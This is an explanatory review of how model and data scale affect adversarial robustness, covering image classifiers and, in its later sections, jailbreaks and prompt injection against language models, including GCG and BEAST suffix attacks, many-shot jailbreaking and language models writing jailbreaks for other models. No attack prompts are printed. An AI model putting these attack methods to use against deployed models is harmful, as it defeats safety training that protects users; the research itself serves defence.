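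This is a good test of the approach, partly because the researchers had left similar networks out of the fit. They excluded networks with under 100 million parameters that trained on more than 10 million good images, because these tended to do worse than the formula predicted. Including them changed the constants only slightly. The network's size also doesn't have to be exactly right, since a network with half the ideal number of parameters needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

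Their best network has 366 million parameters. It trained on 500 million generated samples, about 300 million of them distinct, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Training used over 10²¹ FLOPs, and the network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The formula predicts 73.6% for a network of this size under PGD, a weaker attack, so the network did slightly better than predicted, perhaps because of the real images. Another network, trained without real images, reached 71.7%.

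The network with 267 million parameters was less robust than the one with 79 million because its compute budget allowed too few training images. If we compared only these two networks by parameter count, we might wrongly conclude that size harms robustness.

### Why the two laws differ

When robustness starts at about 70%, ten times the compute adds 1.6 points according to Debenedetti and colleagues and about three according to Bartoldson and colleagues. These estimates are closer than one would expect from two very different formulas, but the gap adds up over several tenfold increases.

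Most of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from data. Debenedetti and colleagues had at most a million generated images, so additional compute went into larger networks, stronger training attacks or more passes over the same images. Bartoldson and colleagues could also use additional compute on new images. In their formula for loss, the term for images is about 0.22 with 5 million good images, while the term for parameters is 0.06 with 267 million parameters. Most of the loss that scale could remove was therefore in the image term, which Debenedetti and colleagues had little room to change. In their own experiments, networks trained with generated images gained more from extra compute than networks trained without them, and they recommend further work on extra data.

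The training recipes also differed. The best of the 320 networks reached only 60.14%, well below the leaderboard results of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues started from the stronger recipe of Wang and colleagues and tuned the learning rate and batch size to the amount of data. A curve fitted to the best of a set of undertrained or badly tuned networks can have a different slope from one fitted to well-tuned networks.

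The second law is the better guide for anyone who can generate many good images. Without such images, the first law is a reasonable warning. Under either law, reaching 90% robustness would take substantial resources.

### Is there a ceiling near 90%?

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much compute goes into training. This prediction assumes unlimited images with an FID of 0, which none of the generators they used achieved. The same formula gives a limit of about 84% at an FID of 1.65 and about 70% at 14.26. This suggests that better generators matter as much as larger networks.

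However, FID does not measure everything a training set needs. A generator that copied the original photographs would have an FID near zero but add nothing new. This may not have distorted the fit, since the seven sets came from reasonably good generators, but it makes the case of FID = 0 hard to interpret.

Even with perfect images, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to the ceiling would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available when they wrote. With that much compute, the formula predicts the highest accuracy, 88.7%, for a network of about 3 trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion images, each 32 pixels wide.

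That is more than 500 million times the compute of their largest run, and when extrapolating that far, the assumed shape of the curve matters more than the data. They fitted three curves. The first two include a minimum loss, while the third, a plain power law through the best networks at each level of compute, does not. For images with an FID of 1.76 and a compute budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the three predict losses of 0.61, 0.63 and 0.50. By their conversion, those losses correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 79% and 88%. The power law's predicted loss is below 0.56, the minimum in the first curve for such images with any amount of compute.

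Bartoldson and colleagues say that their three approaches lead to similar conclusions. This is true of how to divide a budget between parameters and images, but not of the ceiling, because only two of the curves have one built in. With perfect images, those two curves have floors of 0.48 and 0.52, which correspond to ceilings of 90% and 87%.

The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weak point. A straight line fits the trained networks closely, but it would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so it must bend somewhere below the losses reached so far. If it bends before the loss reaches its floor, the accuracy predicted there could be off by several points. The measured networks are good evidence that returns diminish, but much weaker evidence of where they end.

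### Attacks that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues also have an argument for a ceiling on robustness that does not depend on the formula. Some attacked images may no longer show what they are supposed to show, and even a network that sees as people do would get those images wrong.

The research team took the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images on which its best network failed under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, named the object in each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the original, unattacked images.

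The researchers judged an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters named it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. Some of these images clearly show the wrong animal, because the attack had added features of a bird, a deer or a dog. In others, the object had become too blurred or warped to recognise.

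On average, people named about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have named all the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 is 85.31%.

The human figure is very close to the predicted ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues present the two as consistent, but the agreement may well be a coincidence. The network's 73.71% is its accuracy against changes computed from its own gradients. The raters saw changes designed to fool the network, which is a much easier test because the attack has to transfer to people. Nobody can compute a person's gradients, but an attack designed to fool people would presumably do more damage than one that fools them by accident. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that their numbers do not show how people would perform under such an attack. The assumption that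 people would get the other 7,371 images right also favours the human score.

The human score also depends on which network is attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. Attacks on a network with 85% robust accuracy might therefore produce more deceptive images than attacks on this one did, which would lower the human score again.

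Some of the images were also hard before the attack. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it gets 632 unattacked test images wrong. These also count as failures in the robust accuracy figure, and they make up almost a quarter of the 2,629 failures. The attack clearly made the images harder, since people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, but it cannot explain every mistake. Three raters, all from the team that ran the study, are also too few to settle how many images are invalid.

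There is stronger support for the narrower finding that a change of at most 8/255 per pixel value can alter what people see in a picture this small. This undermines the usual assumption that changes within that budget leave the correct answer unchanged. If the 727 judgements are right, a network that always agreed with people would fail on roughly those images, so it could not score much above 93% on the benchmark. The true limit could be lower, because AutoAttack does not search for changes that affect people.

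Invalid images account for only a small part of the gap between the network and people. Removing them raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, so the gap is still 17 points. Most of the images that fool the best network are therefore still recognisable to at least some people.

The same problem may affect training. In one example, a ten-step training attack turned a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but its label stayed "horse". If this happens often, adversarial training teaches the network some wrong answers, and leaving such images out might help. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary.

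### Do the top scores survive stronger attacks?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares the clean accuracy of the robust networks on RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. It covers 98 CIFAR-10 networks at this budget, the newest from 2024. The highest robust accuracy it reports is 75.28%, but an adaptive attack lowers that figure.

*MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) modifies Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which had already had adversarial training. It adds an operation at the activation functions that suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their averages. Amini and colleagues argue that these variations contribute little to ordinary accuracy but transmit much of an attack's effect. The change needs no further adversarial training, and it raised the network's AutoAttack score by 1.57 points.

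An operation that flattens small variations can also mask gradients. RobustBench lists a second result for the same network, from an attack that avoids the masking by using a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues did. Under this attack, robust accuracy falls to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%.

The same has happened to other additions. The table compares each modified network with the adversarially trained network it was built on. The last row is for CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes.

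| Addition | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack | Network without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on Peng and colleagues' network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| A neural differential equation, on a 2021 network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, on Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

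In all four cases, an attack that accounted for the addition removed the whole gain. All these scores are upper bounds on robustness, so the additions may not have weakened the networks, but there is no longer any evidence that they strengthened them. A survey that uses only the AutoAttack column will rank these networks too high.

Plain adversarial training has held up much better. When RobustBench lists both an AutoAttack score and a result from a stronger attack for such a network, the two rarely differ by more than 0.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the score of Wang and colleagues' network from 42.67% to 42.66%. The improvements from larger networks and more images therefore seem to reflect real robustness rather than masked gradients.

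Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% robust accuracy has been the best result since 2024. In April 2026, RobustBench listed no newer CIFAR-10 entry at this perturbation budget, and no higher score that has withstood adaptive attack appears to have been published elsewhere. The leaderboard also shows no stronger attack that has lowered their score, though it doesn't record how many people have tried to find one.

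## Do the gains hold on larger images and against attacks not trained on?

Adversarial training scales on ImageNet much as it does on CIFAR-10. Beyond a certain size, larger networks gain little unless they also train on more images. Networks trained on about a billion web images have reached 71.0% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and much of the improvement carries over to attacks under other norms. But adversarially trained networks usually do worse than ordinary ones when an object appears from an odd angle or in a noisy picture.

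### What a better recipe adds

At the usual size, an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so each step of the training attack takes far more computation. Researchers therefore usually train with one to three steps instead of ten.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, Xie and Yuille (2020) studied how batch normalization and depth affect robustness. Batch normalization rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread over the current batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, and keeping separate statistics for each improved robustness. Adding layers to an already deep network does little for its ordinary accuracy, but accuracy on attacked images kept rising up to 638 layers.

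Later work achieved large gains without making the network bigger. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) made a series of improvements to the training of ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters.

| Change, added to those above | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 64.0% | 37.1% |
| Convolutional stem | 64.2% | 37.6% |
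| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| Heavy augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| 300 passes over the data instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| Three attack steps instead of two | 72.7% | 50.2% |

The stem is the first part of the network to process the picture. The standard stem cuts the picture into separate squares, while a convolutional stem uses small overlapping filters. Augmentation randomly distorts or blends the training pictures.

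Together, these changes added 13 points. Increasing model size also helped. With 50 passes and two attack steps, a small ConvNeXt reached 47.5%, and one with about three times the parameters reached 54.4%. Vision transformers improved from 44.0% to 52.6% with almost four times the parameters. On the original CIFAR-10 images, increasing the parameters nearly sixfold had added little more than one point. Size may have helped more on ImageNet because it has about 25 times as many training images.

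### How much of the ARES gap is due to size?

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced ARES-Bench, which compares 55 ImageNet models. They trained several families of networks adversarially and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255. Swin, in the bottom row, is a transformer that processes an image at several scales.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
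|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, -101 and -152 | 34.1% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| ViT-S and -B | 43.7% | 49.7% | – |
| ConvNeXt-S, -B and -L | 54.3% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-S, -B and -L | 55.6% | 57.3% | 62.3% |

Larger networks are more robust in every family, but differences between families are often greater than those due to size. Swin-L, with 196.5 million parameters, has a robust accuracy 20 points higher than ResNet-101, with 44.5 million. ConvNeXt-S is only slightly larger than ResNet-101, but its robust accuracy is 12 points higher.

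The ResNets were also trained differently, with 95 passes over the data and a simpler optimiser, while the other families had 300 passes. Augmentation and other adjustments to training raised Swin-S from 48.7% to 55.6%, and moving from Swin-S to the larger Swin-L added about as much again. Size alone therefore cannot explain the 20-point gap.

The measurements appear sound. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) reproduced the results for ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L on the same 1,000 pictures before comparing the networks with people. With so few pictures, each figure has a margin of error of about three points.

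### Training on a billion images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvXL, a method that makes adversarial training practical on far more data. It splits the training into a long, lightweight stage and a short, compute-intensive one.

In the first stage, the network trains on images shrunk to 112 × 112 or 84 × 84 pixels, with only one or two attack steps. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the patches, which takes roughly a quarter of the computation. The second stage uses far fewer images, but at full size and with three attack steps.

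A ViT-B trained on ImageNet reached 54.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack when it was trained on full-size images throughout, and 52.5% when the first stage used small images. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage halved the compute for that stage without reducing robustness. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

Web images have captions instead of class labels. AdvXL uses a text encoder from a CLIP-like model to turn each caption into a vector, and trains the image network to match every picture with its own caption. The attack used in training alters the picture to break that match. The text encoder stays fixed, so it adds little computation.

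The next table shows how robustness grew under the same PGD attack. "Pictures seen" counts repeats in the first stage.

| Network | Distinct pictures | Pictures seen | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.3 million | 256 million | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 million | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 789 million | 58.3% |
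| ViT-H | 13 million | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Going from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points with 1.3 million images, but 2.2 points with 13 million images and longer training. More varied images raised ViT-L from 54.7% to 56.1%, even when the network processed no more images in total. The web-scale runs changed both the data and the length of training, so we can't separate their effects.

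The additional pictures apparently help only if they are attacked during training. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a Swin-B that had first learned from 14 million pictures in the ordinary way. It reached 57.4%, compared with 57.3% when adversarial training started from scratch. Singh and colleagues also found no additional benefit from ordinary pretraining on this larger collection. Both results fit the theoretical expectation that more data improve robustness mainly when training rewards robustness.

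AdvXL's largest network, ViT-g, has about one billion parameters. After a final round of training at 336 × 336 pixels, it reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.8% under AutoAttack for ViT-H. Training ViT-g took about 12 times as much computation as training Swin-L, and would have taken about 250 times as much without the shortcuts.

### Why RobustBench shows a lower record

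AdvXL's 71.0% is well above the best ImageNet score on RobustBench, which Bunzel reported in July 2026 as 62.12%, for Swin-L with MeanSparse. AdvXL was tested on the same 5,000 images, with the same attack and perturbation budget, so the leaderboard evidently did not include it. AdvXL's developers measured the score themselves, and nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on the network. Still, AdvXL relies on plain adversarial training, and AutoAttack has rarely overestimated the robustness of networks trained this way by much.

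The leader's 62.12% should be treated with more caution because it includes a gain from MeanSparse, and stronger attacks removed MeanSparse's gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Without MeanSparse, Swin-L scores 59.6% on the leaderboard's pictures, 11.4 points below AdvXL. Liu and colleagues reported 62.3% for the unmodified Swin-L, but they used a different set of 1,000 pictures, and chance could explain the difference.

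### Attacks under other norms

All these networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Singh and colleagues tested their networks against attacks with an ℓ1 budget of 75 and an ℓ2 budget of 2. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it allows large changes in a few places. With a budget of 75, an attacker can turn 25 pixels from black to white.

| Network with a convolutional stem | Parameters | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
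|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 million | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 million | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-S | 22.8 million | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B | 87.1 million | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The larger ConvNeXt is better at resisting the attack it was trained against but is hardly more robust under the other norms. The larger transformer is more robust under all three. Whether size broadens protection depends on the architecture, and small details can matter more than size. In basic training, the convolutional stem raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ2 robustness from 28.9% to 40.2% and its ℓ1 robustness from 8.8% to 18.6%, but its ℓ∞ robustness by only half a percentage point. Singh and colleagues do not establish why.

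AdvXL's ViT-g reached 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, but its larger images complicate comparison with models that use smaller ones. Enlarging an image and its attack pattern together from 224 to 320 pixels a side leaves the changes looking the same, but multiplies their ℓ2 length by 1.43 and their ℓ1 length by about two. A fixed budget therefore allows only a weaker attack on the larger image.

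Testing an earlier ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised its ℓ2 robustness from 47.0% to 56.2% and its ℓ1 robustness from 22.2% to 33.8%. But when Singh and colleagues increased the ℓ2 budget in proportion to image size, the gains from higher resolution were marginal.

Wang and colleagues compared AdvXL with the results at 320 pixels, and it still led by 14.2 points under ℓ2 and 12.9 under ℓ1. The increase from 320 to 336 pixels is too small to explain much of that lead. Large-scale adversarial training therefore seems to broaden protection, at least for transformers. However, ViT-g still misclassifies more than half of the pictures under an ℓ1 attack at this budget.

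### Larger budgets

Robust accuracy falls quickly as the ℓ∞ budget grows. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, trained at 4/255, correctly classifies 75.9% of clean images, 56.1% under attacks at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Training it for another 25 epochs at 8/255 raised accuracy at that budget only to 33.2% and lowered clean accuracy to 71.7%.

Size helped less at the larger budget. After the same further training, ConvNeXt-T reached 29.6% at 8/255, 3.6 points behind the larger network, compared with 6.7 points behind at 4/255. Wang and colleagues report only one budget per norm for AdvXL, so how its lead changes at larger budgets is unknown.

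### Changes outside any pixel budget

Turning an object or redrawing it as a cartoon changes far more pixels than the usual limits on adversarial attacks allow. Liu and colleagues tested their networks on seven datasets of such images. The table compares a small ConvNeXt trained normally, the same design trained adversarially, and an adversarially trained version about four times as large.

| Pictures | Small, ordinary | Small, adversarial | Large, adversarial |
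|---|---|---|---|
| Odd backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 25.3 | 15.8 | 17.7 |
| Viewpoints found by an attack | 17.8 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Photographs that fooled an older network | 31.3 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Noise, blur, weather and digital damage | 50.5 | 36.5 | 40.7 |
| Art and cartoons | 49.6 | 53.7 | 59.4 |
| Sketches | 37.1 | 39.4 | 45.1 |
| Pictures with altered textures | 21.8 | 22.0 | 25.2 |

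(The figures are accuracies, except in the row for noise and damage, which gives one minus a normalized error.)

Scale improves the adversarially trained network on all seven collections. But on the first four, the large version still does worse than the small ordinary network, despite having four times the parameters.

The split makes sense if adversarial training makes networks rely on coarse shapes, because an object's outline survives in a cartoon or sketch but changes with the viewpoint. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, adversarially trained networks could recognise a picture with more of its fine detail filtered out.

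The viewpoint collection is the closest to an attack with no limit on pixel changes, because its creators searched for angles that would mislead a classifier. However, they did not run a separate search for each network tested here.

### Robust encoders for other systems

A single robust CLIP encoder could protect every vision-language model that uses it. Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned an encoder $\phi$ to give an attacked picture nearly the same representation as the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the clean picture:

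$$\min_\phi \sum_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

This training needs no labels or captions. The new encoder's representations stay close to the original's, so it can replace the original in a system such as LLaVA without retraining the language model. The training also isn't tied to one task, because an attack that barely changes the representation has little effect on anything the system computes from it, whether a class or a sentence.

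Keeping the original representations may be important. When Liu and colleagues started ordinary adversarial training on class labels from a CLIP encoder, ViT-B reached 42.8% robust accuracy, compared with 49.7% when trained from scratch. They suggest that the network had to rebuild what it had learned from captions.

Even with the robust encoder that Malik and colleagues tested, LLaVA answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly under attack.

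### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel's VanillaBench measures this drop for 186 networks. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

| Test | Networks | Clean accuracy | Gap to same architecture | Gap to best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 | −12.0 |
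| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 | −29.5 |

Comparing networks with the same architecture gives the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because many robust networks use older designs than the best ordinary ones. This estimate is most reliable for ImageNet, where Bunzel found a direct match for all 30 networks. On the CIFAR datasets, more than half of the matches use a related architecture. Some of the ordinary ImageNet networks were trained with older recipes, so the true reduction may be higher than 8.5 points.

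Larger networks seem to lose less clean accuracy from adversarial training. In the results of Liu and colleagues, ResNet-50 lost 9.8 points and ResNet-152 lost 5.8. The loss fell from 7.1 points for ConvNeXt-S to 6.2 for ConvNeXt-L, and from 4.2 for ViT-S to 2.4 for ViT-B.

AdvXL's clean accuracy of 83.9% is higher than that of any ImageNet network in VanillaBench. But it is 5.7 points below EVA's, the similarly large ordinary transformer that Linsley and colleagues attacked. The two networks learned from different data by different methods, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

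## Does scale make language models harder to attack?

A language model predicts text one token at a time, so its attackers change words instead of pixels. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in an email, web page or other material the model will read for someone else. Researchers can't measure changes to text in brightness steps, so they usually limit how many tokens the attacker may add and how long the search for them may take.

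The results resemble those for images. Increasing size alone does not reliably improve robustness, but larger models learn more from each adversarial example they train on. Extra compute helps attackers too, and in the main study it helped them more than it helped defenders.

### Size without safety training

The closest thing to a controlled test is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit research group FAR.AI. They used the Pythia family, ten sizes of model trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5, a more capable family trained on far more text. To get answers that are clearly right or wrong, they turned the models into classifiers by replacing the final layer, which normally picks the next token, with one that picks between two labels. The Pythia classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and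 the Qwen2.5 models have 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

The team trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of a task:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful and Harmless: which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, or less harmful?
- PasswordMatch: are these two passwords the same?
- WordLength: is the first word longer than the second?

The researchers tested Qwen2.5 on only the first four tasks. The attacks add a short string to the end of the text. The main one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is a white-box attack that adds ten tokens and uses the model's gradients to improve them step by step. The researchers ran it for ten steps on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch and for two on the others, because they couldn't see a trend with model size if the attack nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. They also ran two black-box attacks: BEAST,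 which builds a string of 25 tokens, and a crude one that tries up to 1,280 random strings. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right before the attack.

On IMDB, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful.

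Some of this irregularity is chance. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early account of the Pythia experiments, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) repeated the task training with different random seeds and from slightly earlier copies of the same model. These changes could affect robustness more than a twofold increase in model size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. They suggest that training can reach many solutions that do equally well on clean text, but only some of them resist attacks. A comparison of two or three models can therefore easily show robustness either rising or falling with size.

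The one steady trend came from Qwen2.5 chat models, which the team also tested on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The team counted how often GCG got a model to answer a request it had previously refused, and found that every increase in size made the models harder to attack. But these models had gone through safety training, and the team thinks the larger ones had learned more from it.

### What attackers gain from compute

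The attackers' returns were much more regular. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. The left side is the odds of success. If $a$ is 0.5, an attacker who spends four times as much doubles those odds.

To compare sizes fairly, the researchers measured $\kappa$ as a fraction of the compute used for the model's original training. The exponent $a$ was often smaller for larger models, so additional compute helped the attacker less against them. But size hardly mattered for GCG on PasswordMatch and WordLength, and the exponent rose with size for BEAST on Spam. Larger Pythia models took more steps to break, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

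Other attacks may favour the attacker more as models grow. The same paper describes work by Anil and colleagues, who filled long prompts with examples of bad behaviour for the model to imitate. This often worked better on larger models that can read longer prompts, though it's unclear whether that was because of the extra examples or because models that accept longer prompts are easier to attack.

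### Learning from attacked examples

In each round of adversarial training, the FAR.AI team attacked 200 training examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds brought the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes.

Adversarial training usually maintained or improved accuracy on clean text, whereas it usually reduces image classifiers' accuracy on clean images. The text task may be easier, because a classifier can learn to ignore an odd string at the end of an email without losing information it needs to recognise spam, but an image classifier can't ignore the pixels an attacker changes.

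Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more compute, and smaller models reached the same level with less compute in total. If people have to write the attacks by hand, a larger model makes better use of them, as Howe and colleagues point out. A smaller model is the better choice for a simple task like spam detection if a computer can produce as many attacks as the developer wants. Where larger models began with an advantage, they kept it during adversarial training but did not increase it.

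Larger models coped better when the attack string moved. After training on strings at the end of the text, they kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while on some tasks the smaller models improved slowly or not at all. No size reliably withstood a ten-token string at the beginning, so the training had clearly not taught the models to ignore irrelevant text in general.

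The advantage in transfer also depends on the strength of the test. In the early Pythia experiments, only larger models that trained on random strings became more resistant to GCG. The later paper used a much longer GCG attack and found that small models benefited more than larger ones. The success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%.

### Comparing the compute of attack and defence

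The paper's comparison of the two sides is easiest to follow for Pythia on Spam. After each round of adversarial training, the researchers added up the compute $D$ that the defender had spent so far, both on finding attacked examples and on training. They then ran GCG against the saved model until 2% of the attacks succeeded, and recorded the compute $A$ that this took per email. If both axes are logarithmic, the points for one model lie roughly on a line with slope $s$, which means that

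$$A \propto D^{\,s}.$$

With a slope of 1, doubling $D$ would force the attacker to double $A$. The slopes were below 1 for every model size. At a slope of 0.8, for example, doubling $D$ raises $A$ by a factor of only 1.74. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute, but the attacker needs only 256 times as much. If both sides keep doubling their compute, the attacks succeed more and more often. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

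This corrects an earlier, more optimistic reading. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), one of the researchers, said that doubling the compute used for adversarial training forces the attacker to double theirs too. He added that the defender was already using orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker.

The slope doesn't account for one advantage the defender has. The defender spends $D$ once to protect the model on every input, while an attacker spends $A$ on a single email and may have to spend it many times to get a million spam emails through. But an attacker who finds a string that works on many emails avoids most of that repeated spending.

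Larger models had higher lines, meaning that the same $D$ forced the attacker to spend more. The researchers conclude that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model could eventually cost more than defending it. The inference needs care, because some of the shift comes from the units. Suppose that a model with $N$ parameters takes $kR^s$ attack steps to break after $R$ rounds of training, and that the cost of every step and every round is proportional to $N$. Then

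$$A \propto k\,N^{1-s}D^{\,s}, \qquad \frac{A}{D} \propto k\,R^{\,s-1}.$$

A larger $N$ raises the line even if $k$ is the same for all sizes, but it doesn't change the ratio of the attacker's compute to the defender's. Increasing size can let defence overtake attack only if $k$ grows with size, meaning that larger models take more steps to break after the same number of rounds. Larger Pythia models did take more steps, but the difference between sizes was smaller in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 is much closer to the models people use, so the evidence that defenders will overtake attackers in the long run is currently weak.

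### Why another study found clearer gains

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested three older model families with an attack that uses gradients to choose words and replaces them with near-synonyms. Besides IMDB, the tasks were SST-2 (sentiment in short film reviews), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same), AGNews (the topic of a news item) and DBPedia (the category of an encyclopedia entry). The table gives the attack success rate for the smallest and largest model in each family.

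| Task | T5, 60 million to 11 billion | OPT, 125 million to 13 billion | Llama, 7 billion to 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 84.9% → 47.5% | 23.0% → 15.0% | 13.5% → 13.0% |
| SST-2 | 73.0% → 76.7% | 15.9% → 18.5% | 15.3% → 15.7% |
| MRPC | 95.9% → 92.0% | 21.8% → 11.6% | 11.0% → 11.9% |
| AGNews | 58.1% → 15.3% | 25.9% → 18.1% | 21.6% → 17.7% |
| DBPedia | 59.5% → 11.1% | 27.9% → 20.2% | 23.3% → 26.6% |

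(Two figures for the largest T5 are doubtful. The paper also gives 66.0% for IMDB, apparently by confusion with a related model, and its accuracies for AGNews imply about 8% instead of 15.3%.)

T5 and OPT mostly became more robust with size, and Llama hardly changed. But the larger Llama is less than twice the size of the smaller one, while in the other families the largest model is at least 100 times the size of the smallest. Given how much chance affects robustness in Pythia, we can learn almost nothing about how size affects Llama from two models so close in size.

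The attack is also more limited than GCG because it must roughly preserve the original meaning. A model that understands language better should give the same answer to a paraphrase. It is less obvious that better understanding helps against GCG, which can add any tokens, including gibberish. The difference is similar to that between recognising a sketch of a dog and resisting a change computed from the model's gradients.

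The task also matters. T5's largest gains came on AGNews and DBPedia, where many words indicate the same topic, so plenty of evidence remains after a few are replaced. In MRPC, changing one word can determine whether two sentences match, and it can also change the correct answer. In one published example, the attack replaced "culvert" with "drains" in the first sentence and "septic" in the second, so a model that then labels the sentences as different may be correct.

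The way a model gives its answer also affects the trend. On IMDB, attack success against OPT fell by 8 points from the smallest model to the largest when the models answered in words, and by 15 points when Yang and colleagues added a separate classification layer. Nearly all of the difference came from the small models, which were easier to attack with the added layer.

### When the attacker is also a language model

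Both studies hold the attacker's method fixed, but attackers can use better models too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models write jailbreaks for other language models, in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. The attackers had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

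More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. Attack success depended most on the capability gap between attacker and target. Attacks often succeeded when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, but success dropped sharply once the target was more capable. Panfilov and colleagues therefore predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. The same relationship implies that a model already in use becomes easier to attack whenever someone releases a more capable open model.

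This is the best evidence that general progress makes models harder to jailbreak, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. More capable models are often newer and may have had more or better safety training, and nobody outside the companies knows how much. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their capability predicted, and the researchers left them out when fitting the curve for target models. They attribute this robustness to heavy safety tuning, which suggests that training against misuse can more than make up for much lower capability. The attacks imitated human persuasion, and the study did not test whether more capable models are better at resisting gradient-based attacks.

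### Public competitions

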